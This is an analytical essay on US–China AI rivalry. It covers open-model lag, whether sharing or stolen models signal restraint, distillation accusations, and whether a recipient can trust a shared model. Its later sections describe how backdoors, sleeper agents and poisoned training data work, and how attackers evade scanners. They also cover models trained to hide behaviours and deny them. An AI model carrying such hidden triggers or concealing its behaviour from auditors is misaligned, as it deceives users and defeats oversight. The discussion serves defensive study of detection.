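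Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can handle, measured by how long each task would take a person. It estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about 4.4 months, which means the closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), policymakers in Washington had taken comfort in an American lead of six to twelve months until Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3* (2026), judging the model at least four months behind and probably six. Most of the evidence favours Mowshowitz, and nearly all the careful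 estimates fall between three and eight months.

The lag also varies by capability, and a rival would presumably worry more about cyber-attacks than about essay-writing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, reports a lag at the upper end of AISI's four-to-seven-month range.

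Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found it well short of the best American models. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the leading models did so on about 20. A leader that shared its best hacking model in July would therefore have given up more than the general index suggested.

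### Models the public has not seen

All these estimates count from a leading model's public release, although its developer may have had it for months. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave an unusual view of this hidden lead in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

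The August model had stayed inside the company for more than three months. If the leader typically holds a model for three months before releasing it, a rival that looks four months behind is really seven months behind. The gap may widen if companies decide never to sell some models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who worried that AI's power was growing faster than humans' ability to control it. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, which would narrow the true gap.

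An unreleased model should also leak more slowly, because outsiders can't train on the outputs of a system they can't use. Sharing such a model would therefore be better evidence of restraint than sharing one already on sale. But if the developer has withheld it because it is dangerous, sharing it raises k, the leader's other losses from the transfer.

The rival would have to know how far ahead the leader's unreleased models were to see how much the leader was giving up. Published loss figures help a little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as accepting that such figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". But a government that wanted to hide a model could leave it out of the published figures.

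### Sharing early

Defenders of sharing can reply that a capability which leaks in six months is still exclusive for six months. Whether sharing it still reassures the rival depends on when the leader could use its advantage. Suppose the opportunity to dominate is equally likely to arise at any time in the next year, and the rival will have an equivalent model after four months. The opportunity then comes before the leak in a third of cases, so L is about 0.67. A transfer of 0.8 just separates the types, but one of 0.5 doesn't.

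The table gives the smallest transfer that separates them, with the original numbers, for different lags and periods of danger.

| Time until the rival has an equivalent | Opportunity arises within 12 months | Opportunity arises within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.87 | No transfer is enough |
| 6 months | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 9 months | 0.54 | 0.75 |

So the reply works best when a decisive advantage could come soon. A hegemony-seeking leader would be much more reluctant to give up a few months' head start with today's model if that advantage could come within a year. If it is several years away, the head start matters little to either type of leader.

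A month's lead may also matter more than it used to. Mowshowitz remarks that "the months are denser now". Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year is for models trained to reason at length before answering, compared with 6 for models without that training. Four months of progress at the faster rate would take more than nine months at the slower one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, found rapid gains in the abilities that AI research requires. If AI speeds up the next round of research, a leader could extend a short head start before the rival caught up.

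The date of a transfer is therefore part of the signal. Suppose the rival will have an equivalent model in six months and the opportunity to dominate could come at any time in the next twelve. According to the table, a transfer of 0.67 is enough if the leader shares now. If it waits five months and the opportunity could still come at any time in the following twelve, no transfer is enough, because L has risen to 0.92. A leader that sought hegemony but wanted credit for generosity would wait until the capability was about to spread, so a rival should give little weight to a late transfer.

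For example, an American offer on 3 December 2026 to share the weights of Claude Fable 5, released in June, would have given Beijing almost no evidence of restraint, because Moonshot had already published a better model by Raschka's index. Offering Fable 5.2 would have been stronger evidence, and offering Anthropic's unreleased November model would have been stronger still.

### Know-how and computing power

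A leader could signal restraint more convincingly by sharing know-how and chips than by sharing a finished model's weights, because know-how and chips should leak more slowly. If L is 0.75 for weights and 0.3 for know-how, the smallest transfer that separates the types is 0.87 for weights and 0.56 for know-how.

The evidence is mixed on how quickly know-how spreads. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced this major new method in only about four months, releasing its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis says open models were gaining on the leaders in late 2023, but OpenAI pulled ahead again with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Individual methods seem to spread faster than the ability to find the next one. Epoch AI reports that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on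 average and never by less than four.

Chips could explain that persistent gap instead, but some evidence suggests that know-how matters more than outsiders assume. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and in many cases far less. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January, is 5.8 × 10²⁴, about a seventeenth of McCandlish's upper limit. The difference in computing power could still be large, but smaller than many people had supposed. McCandlish's figure also excludes the computing power developers need for experiments and for running trained models.

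Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that export controls on chips can delay China but can't decide who leads in AI. L for chips could still be low over the next year or two, the period that matters if the danger is close.

The reply therefore holds only for some kinds of transfer. Know-how is of little use without chips, so the leader would have to share it with a rival that had enough computing power, or also supply some chips. Either would be a much larger concession than handing over a finished model.

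### The political price at home

Helping a rival also hurts a leader politically at home, even if the rival would have got the capability anyway. American politicians already disagree about whether companies should be free to publish their models' weights, and a president who gave a frontier model directly to Beijing could expect a far angrier response. On this argument, the president's willingness to face that anger is evidence of good intentions.

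In the model, the argument fails if both types of leader lose the same amount of domestic support by sharing. Suppose everything leaks and this loss is d. A restrained leader shares only if ks + d is less than c. But a hegemony-seeking leader that meets this condition also does better by sharing, just as it did when it could secure peace by burning money, so the loss of support makes sharing rarer but not more informative.

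Sharing could separate the types if it did more political damage to a hegemony-seeking leader than to a restrained one. When everything leaks, a transfer of 0.5 separates them only if the political loss is above 30 for the hegemony-seeking leader and below 15 for the restrained one. For a transfer of 0.8, the limits are 18 and 12. A leader whose supporters wanted dominance might well lose more of them by helping the rival. But voters may also forgive a known hawk for a concession that they would punish in a dove, hence the saying that only Nixon could go to China. If so, the restrained leader would lose more by sharing, and the rival would have even less reason to treat it as proof of restraint.

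## Why does stolen capability say nothing about the victim's intentions?

A rival that steals a frontier model ends up with the same file as one that receives it as a gift, but only the gift can be evidence of restraint. The leader decides whether to give the model away, and a leader with different intentions might decide differently. Whether a theft succeeds depends on the thief's skill and the leader's security.

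### Updating on a theft

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. Let R mean that the leader is restrained, H that it seeks hegemony, and E the event that the rival observes. The rival's new belief should be

P(R | E) = P(E | R) × P(R) / [P(E | R) × P(R) + P(E | H) × P(H)]

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the leader is restrained, and its hackers have a 30 per cent chance of stealing a model from either a restrained or an unrestrained leader. The probability that the leader is restrained and the theft succeeds is 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. The total probability that the theft succeeds is 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.30. After a successful theft, the rival should therefore believe there is a 0.12 / 0.30, or 40 per cent, chance that the leader is restrained, the same as before. The chance of theft cancels out whenever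 it is the same for both types of leader.

A voluntary transfer differs from theft because one type is more likely than the other to make one. The table compares the two events, again with illustrative numbers.

| Event | Chance if the leader is restrained | Chance if it seeks hegemony | Belief that it is restrained, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary transfer | 20% | 2% | 87% |
| Theft, both types equally well guarded | 30% | 30% | 40% |
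| Theft, hegemony-seeking leader better guarded | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Theft, restrained leader better guarded | 20% | 30% | 31% |

The last two rows show what happens if the types differ in how well they protect their models. A hegemony-seeking leader has more to lose from theft, so it might spend more on security. But it might neglect security in its hurry, while a restrained leader might take more care because it worries about misuse. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

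Both are probably small, because a capable state could steal from either type. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a scale of five security levels, on which a developer at the highest level could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that any quick fix could raise them to four or five within a few months. Companies may have improved since then. But as long as the best-resourced spies can usually get in, a successful theft is poor evidence of which type they stole from.

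In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices. A state can send signals of its intentions "on the cheap", as the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* puts it. Indices are evidence of how a state will behave that would take too much sacrifice to fake, or that is too much a part of what the state is. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed one such index: American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Allies were working on a bomb, although nobody had meant to tell him.

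A theft is also an index, since the victim doesn't normally stage it, but it indicates the state of the victim's security rather than its intentions. A transfer starts out as a signal and becomes an index only if the sender would lose too much by faking it.

### A narrower gap without trust

A thief may still be safer afterwards, because stolen capability narrows the gap whatever the thief believes about the victim. In the earlier example, a rival that would lose 20 from conflict and 100 from domination waits if it puts the chance of domination at 20 per cent or less. Suppose it again starts with a 40 per cent belief in the leader's restraint, and that acquiring a certain model would halve the leader's chance of dominance. If the rival steals the model, it still sees a 60 per cent chance that the leader seeks hegemony, so it puts the chance of domination at 30 per cent and attacks. If the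 leader gives it the model, the rival lowers its estimate that the leader seeks hegemony to 13 per cent, puts the chance of domination at about 7 per cent, and waits.

Theft alone would calm this rival only if the stolen capability cut the leader's chance of dominance by at least two-thirds, which may be a lot to expect from one stolen model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, writes that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how its developer made it. The developer's engineers also don't teach the thief anything, although Banerjee suspects that anyone able to steal the weights would probably have taken many of the developer's research secrets too. The most valuable model to steal would be an unreleased one that could speed up the thief's own AI research.

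Thieves also have reason to keep quiet. Banerjee notes that if the world learned that a state had stolen an American model, the state would suffer diplomatically and the developer would tighten its security. If the theft goes undetected, the rival knows that the gap has narrowed but the leader doesn't, so the leader may go on acting as if it were further ahead than it is.

### Does the prospect of theft discourage a race?

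Winning an AI race is worth less if rivals can steal whatever the winner builds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this argument against racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of intellectual work. They think dominating other states would probably take a large lead, since a rival only slightly behind could still defend itself. A state that can steal a model's weights, and is skilled enough to use and improve them, may never fall that far behind.

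Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the effect with a simple game between two states. At first, a state gets 4 if it races alone and 3 if both hold back, so each is tempted to race. They then lower the payoff from racing alone to 3, because theft, sabotage and the difficulty of building a big lead all make dominance less likely. If one state holds back, the other now does no better by racing than by holding back too. The payoffs only rank the outcomes, and theft is just one of the reasons for the change, so the game doesn't measure the effect of theft alone.

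Theft could also benefit safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. If theft reduces that value, developers should have less reason to cut corners. By the same logic, better security could intensify a race, because the winner would keep its prize for longer and the loser would have more to fear.

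This argument assumes that the victim takes the loss calmly, but the victim might speed up to restore its lead, hide its work or retaliate. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a foreign power obtains the weights of an advanced model called Agent-2. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the episode to illustrate how a leak can set off a sprint to copy and scale up a system. It also argues that mistrust prevents states from verifying each other's conduct, and that reciprocal hacking makes the situation more fragile.

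Secrecy makes it hard for rivals to slow down together, because neither can tell how far the other has got. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. In the model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

We have little direct evidence about which effect would be stronger. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in its role-playing games about an AI race. Good outcomes nearly always required coordination between players who had strong incentives to compete. The games suggest that players expect theft, but they may race anyway.

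### What a thief might learn anyway

Someone who breaks into a developer's network may find emails, contracts and planning papers as well as weights. These documents might show what the leader means to do with its AI, and they could be more believable than anything a diplomat said because nobody wrote them for the thief to read. Finding a plan to disable the rival's nuclear forces would alarm the rival more than finding no such plan would reassure it, since the plan might be stored elsewhere or a later government might write one. A company's files may also reveal very little about what the government wants. Whatever the thief learns about intentions comes from the documents, so it would learn just as much if it copied them and left the model behind.

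The victim's response to a theft might be more informative than the theft itself, because the victim chooses how to respond. Suppose that a restrained leader would respond mildly 30 per cent of the time and a hegemony-seeking one 10 per cent of the time. If the rival initially sees a 40 per cent chance that the leader is restrained, a mild response should raise that to 67 per cent. A harsh response should lower it only to 34 per cent, because most restrained leaders would also be angry enough to respond harshly.

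Even a mild response is hard to interpret. The leader may not have noticed the theft, or it may have a much better model that it hasn't released. It could also tell the rival to keep what it took, but that would be the latest possible transfer. The rival already has the model, so either type of leader would give up almost nothing by letting the rival keep it.

A leader might also allow a theft on purpose. A president who wanted to share a model but feared the reaction in Congress could let foreign spies take it and then blame the company's security. But the spies couldn't easily distinguish this from an ordinary theft. Suppose one restrained leader in ten would let the spies in, no hegemony-seeking leader would, and spies who aren't let in succeed half the time. A theft then has a 55 per cent chance of succeeding if the leader is restrained and a 50 per cent chance if the leader seeks hegemony.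 If the rival had put the chance that the leader is restrained at 40 per cent, a successful theft would raise it only to about 42. The president could explain the gesture in private, but would then have to trust the rival to keep the secret. Obviously weak security might also make the spies suspect a trap.

### Stalin's atomic spies

The best-known theft of a strategic technology took place during the Second World War. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, worked on the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos and passed information about them to the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist who also worked there, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and several ways of purifying plutonium. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that the spies saved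 Soviet scientists a year or two.

The atomic secrets that Fuchs and Hall passed to the Soviet Union gave Stalin no reason to trust Washington. Both men acted against the wishes of the governments they worked for, so their help showed only their own sympathies. Many nuclear scientists wanted to share their knowledge openly with the world, but the American government firmly refused.

If anything, the spies gave Stalin unwelcome news about American intentions. Roosevelt had agreed in 1943 to share the work with Britain, and the two governments had promised not to tell anyone else unless both consented. Through his spies, Stalin knew that his allies were building a powerful weapon and hiding it from him. When Truman mentioned a new weapon to him at Potsdam in July 1945, without saying that it was atomic, Stalin had known about the project for years. The secrecy was still weak evidence of hostility,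 since even a government with modest aims might keep such a weapon secret from a dictator in wartime.

Stalin was suspicious of almost everyone, so his distrust doesn't prove that theft never reassures. He might well have distrusted a gift too. But the case shows how a theft can narrow a gap and still leave both sides more hostile. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, mainly because of the Soviet test. Americans were also outraged to learn that their wartime ally had been stealing atomic secrets, and The New York Review of Books suggests that the British never appreciated the strength of American feeling.

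### The agents who seemed too good to be true

Soviet intelligence sometimes doubted even the secrets its own spies had obtained. Kim Philby, Guy Burgess, Donald Maclean, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross had all studied at Cambridge and spied for Moscow from inside British institutions. Cairncross supplied the specifications of the German Tiger tank's armour and, in 1943, German plans for the battle of Kursk. Yet The New York Review of Books reports that officials at intelligence headquarters in Moscow repeatedly suspected the five of working for Britain.

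Their doubts seem to have come less from the material itself than from how easily the agents had obtained it. Philby joined British intelligence after a chance meeting with a fellow journalist, then moved easily into its main espionage service, where he took charge of counter-intelligence against Russia. When his Soviet handler asked for a list of British spies working in Russia, Philby said there were none. The Centre took this as proof that he was lying. By 1944 it had concluded that all five were acting on British instructions, because no competent service would have trusted people with known communist pasts. An investigator, Elena Modrzhinskaya, compiled a dossier that supposedly confirmed this. The Centre eventually cleared all five.

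The officials' reasoning was sensible given what they believed about the British. Suppose they began with a 10 per cent suspicion that an agent was a plant, and thought a plant would have a 50 per cent chance of getting such easy access but a real spy only a 5 per cent chance. The agent's easy access should then have raised their suspicion to about 53 per cent. But they overestimated the British, which The New York Review of Books blames partly on the officials' reading of pulp novels about the secret service. If real spies could get in just as easily as plants, the suspicion should have stayed at 10 per cent.

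The Centre doubted whether the secrets it had obtained were genuine, which is a separate question from whether Britain was friendly. But a state that steals an AI model could make the same mistake. If it overestimates the developer's security, an easy theft will look like a trap, and it may hesitate to use a good model.

### Distillation

In 2026 the American government accused Chinese companies of taking capability by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers rather than stealing its weights. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model. Someone who distils it needs their own chips and engineers, reproduces only part of what the original can do, and can only work from a model that outsiders can access. The developer keeps the weights and can block the accounts it detects.

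Distillation also differs legally from breaking into a network to copy a secret file, which is theft by any ordinary standard. Distillers often pay for the answers they collect, and the usual complaint is that they broke the seller's terms of use. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (April 2026), Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the legal status of distillation ambiguous and notes that American firms have used similar methods on one another.

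The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed accusation on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI used it to extract billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models. The companies allegedly used middlemen known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

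Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but both came out later that year. They also call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, which is a much stronger claim than saying the companies used it.

Even if every allegation is true, Beijing could not have learned from distillation that Washington was restrained. American companies sold access to their models for revenue and tried to keep Chinese users out, and they would have done both whether or not their government was restrained.

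China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The commerce ministry replied in more detail. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common practice and accused Washington of double standards because some American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models. The ministry offered to discuss AI on equal terms but promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

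The spokesperson also called the accusations further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power. Xiao had argued more mildly in April that Washington now cared almost as much about slowing its competitors as about staying ahead. Both drew conclusions from how the victim reacted. But a restrained American government would very probably have complained too, if only to protect its companies' income, so the complaint should have changed Beijing's view of American intentions very little.

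## Could the recipient trust the model it was given?

Unlike a thief, who can be fairly sure that the owner wanted to keep the model, a recipient has to wonder why the leader chose to hand it over. The leader may have sabotaged the model first, or the model may be sound but inferior to one the leader is keeping secret.

Sabotage is a worse problem than a gift that falls short of the leader's best model. A weaker model is at worst worthless, but a sabotaged one can leave the recipient worse off than before, because the recipient may be using it to run its power grid or plan its defence by the time the sabotage takes effect. In the earlier example, a hegemony-seeking leader gets 50 if it refuses to share and 45 if it honestly transfers half of its chance of dominance. If sabotage instead left it with an 80 per cent chance, its payoff from sharing would be 75, and it would rather share than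 refuse. A recipient that can't rule this out shouldn't take the offer as evidence of restraint.

### How a backdoor works

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors hidden in a model's weights from those hidden in the code that runs them. Loading a tampered model file can run malicious code, but ordinary security software can look for such code, and a careful recipient could take only the weights and write its own code to run them.

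A backdoor in the weights is harder to find. The developer trains the model to follow a conditional rule, such as "if this phrase appears, do that", and the rule ends up among billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. Researchers at Anthropic built such models, known as sleeper agents, which behaved normally until a particular marker appeared in the prompt. Microsoft notes that various kinds of further safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

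Testing can miss a backdoor because the tester has to find a prompt that triggers it. If one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, a million random tests have about a one in a thousand chance of including it. A backdoored model would behave well on ordinary prompts, so passing every test doesn't rule out a backdoor. The government sharing the model could also choose a trigger that testers would be unlikely to come across in peacetime.

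### What cryptographers have proved

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a sufficiently skilled tester could always find the backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a program that approves or refuses loans. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has set aside. But the company may have built in a way to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

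In the formal definition, an honest training algorithm produces a classifier h. A dishonest company uses another algorithm, which produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the company can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from h. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the classifier.

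Their first theorem applies to any classifier, but it assumes that testers can only submit inputs and see the answers. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a hidden signature check to the classifier, and an input with a valid signature activates the backdoor. As long as nobody can forge signatures, a tester without the key can't find even one input on which the original and the backdoored classifier differ. Seeing some inputs that activate the backdoor doesn't help the tester make new ones.

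In the second theorem, the tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The company runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. To tell the result from an honestly trained classifier, the tester would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers assume are intractable. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Large language models have many layers and are trained differently.

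Both theorems concern classifiers, so they don't establish what a recipient could find in a frontier language model. But they suggest that a recipient with only hosted access would be in the worst position to test the model. Like the tester in the first theorem, it could only send questions. The leader could also replace the model after the tests.

More recent theory is more favourable to the recipient. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who teaches a model to recognise a trigger only through labelled examples. If the training works, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain a model that recognises the trigger about as reliably. The attacker therefore could not install a trigger that was too complicated for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters,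 the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

A government that gives away a model could also plant a backdoor without labelled examples, by altering the weights directly or tampering with the random numbers. Kaneko's result covers neither method. The recipient would also need examples of the trigger, and it might have none until someone used the backdoor against it.

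The recipient may sometimes be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) builds on an idea called random self-reducibility. In the simplest case, the recipient wants the value of a linear function f at x. It picks a random number r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. The model never sees x, so a trigger hidden in x is very unlikely to reach it. This method depends on the mathematical structure of the correct answers, and there is no obvious way to split up a request for a battle plan in this way.

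### Poisoned training data

An attacker may not need to control the training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would become impractical for large models.

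The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more data. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of data. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. Each of these documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

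A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. But producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

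A leader that trains the model itself can use as many poisoned documents as it wants. The study matters more if the leader shares its training data, because the recipient would then have to find a few hundred bad documents among many millions. The study also raises the possibility that someone else poisoned the public web pages the leader trained on. If the recipient found the resulting backdoor, it would probably blame the leader.

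### How well detection works

Microsoft's scanner looks for three signs of a backdoor. A trigger tends to dominate the model's attention and make its output much less varied. An incomplete version of the trigger often works too. Backdoored models also tend to reproduce fragments of the text used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner extracts memorised text and ranks the suspicious fragments. It needs the model's weights, so a recipient with only hosted access couldn't use it.

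According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a backdoor scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Each of those backdoors produced a fixed response. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters.

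A trigger that isn't a fixed phrase is harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. To test the scanner's assumption that such a model's output would reveal the backdoor, the researchers drew 512 samples of text from it. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that sample wouldn't have activated it.

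An attacker who knows the detection method can hide a backdoor much better. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in all 14 backdoored models by analysing their weights, without running them. The method failed on all 16 models after the attacker adapted to it.

Other research looks for bad motives more generally. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. One behaviour was a secret geopolitical loyalty, which is close to what a recipient would fear. An AI investigator then questioned each model and had up to ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It guessed correctly in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. The tool helped most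 with models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from examples, and hardly at all if further training had penalised those models for confessing.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a better result on smaller models from the same collection. Its method worked on all seven models tested, but the researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their hidden behaviour clearly. A rival's saboteurs would presumably try to keep the hidden behaviour from showing clearly.

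How much a clean scan should reassure the recipient therefore depends on whom it suspects. Suppose the recipient initially puts the chance of sabotage at 30 per cent. If the model passes a scanner that catches 36 in 41 backdoors, that estimate should fall to about 5 per cent. If the leader knows how the scanner works and can always evade it, the estimate should stay at 30 per cent. A leading AI power would know how published scanners work, although the recipient could build a secret one.

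The recipient could also monitor the model's internal activity while using it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which researchers used simple measurements of a sleeper agent's internal activity to tell imminent misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly, without knowing the trigger. But researchers had built those sleeper agents for the experiments, and it is unclear how well the measurements would work on a model whose makers had prepared for them.

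### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chips

Governments already suspect each other's AI products. In mid-July 2025 the Trump administration allowed the American company Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chips to China, after blocking the sales in April. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chips' "backdoor safety risks" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely. It also pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions (TRT World, 2025).

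Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor for remote access or control. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it also argued that a deliberate kill switch would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the government's access made people trust it less.

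The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in May 2025. In November 2026 one of them, Bill Foster, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately accepted that it could implement the bill's tracking measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's trade association had publicly called the measures "potentially infeasible", and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

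None of this is evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. Nvidia could track its chips, but that doesn't mean it did, and locating a chip is different from switching it off. Beijing may also have had another motive, since it wants Chinese companies to buy more Chinese chips. But the suspicion wasn't absurd, because members of Congress were asking for something similar. The hardware-enabled guarantees discussed earlier would raise the same suspicion, because a recipient would see a mechanism that lets it use a model but not copy it as foreign control over its own computers.

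Chinese authorities have since become suspicious of models too. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the authorities told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws in them allowed American surveillance.

### American tests of Chinese models

The United States has been in something like the recipient's position, because many American companies use Chinese open-weight models. CAISI, the government's testing centre, evaluated several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found security shortcomings. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), the most secure of them was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. The DeepSeek models also gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers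 to politically sensitive questions as the American ones.

These are demonstrated flaws, but neither is a backdoor. Anyone, including China's enemies, can exploit a model that is easy to divert, and the most likely explanation is that DeepSeek spent less effort on security. The political slant is probably deliberate, but testers can find it by asking ordinary questions.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, comes closer to conditional behaviour. CAISI found that it was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An American who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship, but CAISI found it because language is an obvious condition to vary.

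A model could also be made to sabotage its work when the user appears to have a particular employer. In May 2026 the American contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on five coding models, four of them Chinese, to see whether they responded differently when the user seemed to work for the US government. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* says the company concluded that the Chinese models carry risks for American software. A test like this could expose crude sabotage, but it would miss a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase.

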